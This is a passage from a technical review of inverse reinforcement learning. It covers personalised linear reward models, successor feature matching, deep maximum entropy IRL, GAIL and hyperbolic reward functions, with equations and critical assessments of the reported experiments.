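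The alternatives did worse. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model for each user was no better than leaving it unchanged, which suggests that features learned without distinguishing between users do not capture how users differ. Nonlinear models for each user performed poorly, probably because ten comparisons were too few to fit their many parameters. Two language models of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given the ten comparisons in the prompt.

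Testing on simulated users favours the linear method because their preferences are a weighted sum. In a more realistic test, eight or ten existing reward models replaced the simulated users, with 50 comparisons for adaptation. The linear method matched or beat the two simpler baselines in most cases. These reward models reflect the averaged opinions of groups, so the test does not show how well the method would adapt to individuals.

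Learning shared features requires many raters. Barreto and colleagues bound the difference between the model's error on the training data and its error in the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, the bound does not shrink to zero no matter how many comparisons each rater makes. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√m as the number of raters, m, grows. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a newly drawn rater.

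Barreto and colleagues suggest that each learned feature can be interpreted as a criterion that people use, but it could also be an arbitrary mixture of several criteria. The data do not determine the individual features, because for any invertible matrix M, replacing φ with Mφ and every w_h with (Mᵀ)⁻¹w_h leaves all the rewards unchanged. A designer who wants interpretable weights needs a further constraint or some features with known meanings. Barreto and colleagues note that it would be easy to add such features, for example measures of safety or factual accuracy.

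### Imitation by matching successor features

Learned features can also help to imitate an expert without recovering a reward. In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) set w to the difference μ_E − μ(π), much as Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm does. The projection algorithm solves a complete reinforcement learning problem before each update to w, whereas Jain and colleagues take only a small step towards a better policy before recomputing w. They estimate the successor features ψ(s, a), so the dot product w·ψ(s, a) immediately gives the value of each action under the current weights.

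A network with its own training task learns the features at the same time. Jain and colleagues tried six kinds of features, and those trained to predict the next state worked best. Random features did well for a simulated four-legged robot but badly on the other tasks. None of the features depends on the expert's actions, so the method needs only a record of the expert's states, which could allow it to learn from video or motion capture.

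The researchers tested the method on ten simulated movement tasks with one demonstration each, averaging over ten training runs. Its average score was 16 per cent higher than that of the competing methods, two of which also used the expert's actions. When they switched to a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm, their method did almost as well as before, while the adversarial methods got worse. They had to write their own versions of some of the competing methods, so the size of the advantage may depend partly on those implementations.

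The feature-matching guarantee holds only for rewards that are linear in the learned features. Jain and colleagues expect these features to be rich enough to express the expert's reward, and the scores on the ten tasks support this. As in the projection algorithm, w is not an estimate of that reward.

### Neural-network rewards and adversarial imitation

Methods with fully nonlinear rewards became established between 2011 and 2016. Gaussian-process IRL, which Levine, Popović and Koltun introduced in 2011, treats the reward as an unknown function that takes similar values at similar feature vectors. Deep maximum entropy IRL, from 2015, uses a neural network with parameters θ. The gradient of its log-likelihood is

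Σ [x_E(s) − x(s)] ∇R_θ(s), summed over all states,

where x_E(s) and x(s) are the expert's and the model's expected visits to s, and ∇R_θ(s) is the gradient of the reward with respect to θ. For a linear reward this gradient is φ(s), and the formula reduces to μ_E − μ(w). For a network, the log-likelihood is generally not concave, so training can end at a poor solution.

A limited form of feature matching still holds if the network's last layer is linear. The gradient for that layer is the difference between the expert's and the model's expectations of the features that feed into it, so these expectations match wherever the gradient is zero.

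Computing the model's visits exactly is impossible in large problems. Guided cost learning (2016) instead estimates the normalising constant Z from sampled trajectories, using a policy that it trains alongside the reward.

In the same year, Ho and Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the learner uses the classifier's output as a reward for behaving like the expert. If D is the classifier's probability that a pair came from the expert, the classifier maximises

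E_expert[ log D ] + E_learner[ log(1 − D) ].

Feature matching is the special case with a linear classifier. Let D = 1/(1 + exp(−w·φ)). The objective is then concave in w, and its gradient at w = 0 is half the difference between the expert's average features and the learner's. So w = 0, which gives every pair a probability of 1/2, is optimal exactly when the two averages match. If some policy matches the expert's feature expectations, the learner's best policies are therefore exactly those that do, ignoring GAIL's entropy bonus.

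A more flexible classifier can detect differences that don't show up in feature expectations. Suppose A, B and C have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). A coin toss between A and B then matches the feature expectations of an expert who goes to C. But a neural network can easily distinguish C's features from those of A and B, so the learner has to go to C to match the expert. If the classifier could represent any function, the learner would have to match the expert's occupancy measure, and would therefore match the expert's value under every Markov reward.

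But a flexible classifier can also pick up accidental details of a few demonstrations. Jain and colleagues report that adversarial methods often need several extra techniques to keep training stable. GAIL scored below the best demonstration in all five Atari games that Brown and colleagues used. In Breakout, it scored 0.28, while the best demonstration scored 32. Brown and colleagues attribute these results to the difficulty of matching noisy and suboptimal demonstrations. Successful training also leaves no useful reward to inspect, because the ideal classifier then gives every state-action pair a probability of 1/2.

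In recent work, these methods often serve as baselines. Jain and colleagues compared their own approach with adversarial methods related to GAIL, and deep maximum entropy IRL is one of the baselines in an October 2026 study of hyperbolic rewards.

### Replacing the dot product with a distance

That study, by Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keeps one parameter per feature but replaces the weighted sum with

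R(s) = −½ d(φ(s), θ)²,

where d is a distance and θ is the point in feature space with the highest reward. With ordinary straight-line distance, this expands to

R(s) = θ·φ(s) − ½‖φ(s)‖² − ½‖θ‖².

Apart from the constant at the end, this is a linear reward with one extra feature, ‖φ(s)‖², whose weight is always −½. This reward can express a preference for moderate feature values, but each feature still contributes to it separately.

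The hyperbolic version measures distance in a curved space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from any point. It gives each vector an extra coordinate, φ₀ = √(1 + ‖φ‖²) and θ₀ = √(1 + ‖θ‖²), and sets

d = arcosh(θ₀φ₀ − θ·φ),

where arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. This makes the features interact. For θ = (0, 0), raising the second feature from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the reward by 0.32 if the first feature is 0.1, but by only 0.23 if the first is 0.9.

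With 15 features, this reward has 15 parameters, while a weighted sum that included every pairwise product would have 120. It needs fewer because θ determines all the interactions, but this also means the learner cannot adjust them one by one. The fitting problem is also no longer guaranteed to be convex. Rusu and colleagues leave a factor out of the gradient to avoid numerical problems, so their procedure does not exactly maximise the likelihood.

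The researchers tested the method on Objectworld, a benchmark from the 2011 work on Gaussian-process IRL. Coloured objects are scattered over a grid, and the features are the distances to the nearest object of each colour. The reward is 1 within three cells of the first colour and two cells of the second, −1 within three cells of the first colour alone, and 0 elsewhere. On a 32 by 32 grid with 50 objects, policies from the hyperbolic rewards lost less value than those from linear, straight-line-distance and neural-network rewards. These policies also did better when the researchers moved the objects.

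The hyperbolic reward can only approximate the true reward in Objectworld. If it assigns two feature vectors a reward of at least c, it also assigns at least c to every point on the line segment between them, because the points within a given distance of θ form a convex set. The true reward lacks this property. It is 1 at distances of (1, 1) and 0 at (5, 9), but −1 at their midpoint, (3, 5). A large enough neural network could represent this pattern, so the network's worse results probably come from limited data or difficult training.

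The second test used recordings of people walking around a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. The features were the visitor's two coordinates and distances to 13 exhibits. Rusu and colleagues used 18 of the 26 recorded paths for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing. A hyperbolic reward with 15 parameters predicted the test paths better than a neural network with 1,601, but four paths are too few for a reliable ranking.

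Rusu and colleagues also checked whether the interactions in the fitted reward correspond to real behaviour by comparing the strength of the interaction for each of the 78 pairs of exhibits with how closely visits to the two exhibits went together. The correlation was 0.52 for the best hyperbolic reward and 0.21 for the neural network. After a correction for the overlap between pairs, only the hyperbolic result was statistically significant. They report a correlation of −0.07 for the linear reward, but a linear reward has exactly zero interaction for every pair, so this number can only come from rounding error. They also seem to have included the paths used to fit the rewards when measuring joint visits, so the result shows that the interactions describe these visitors but does not test whether they would predict the behaviour of others.
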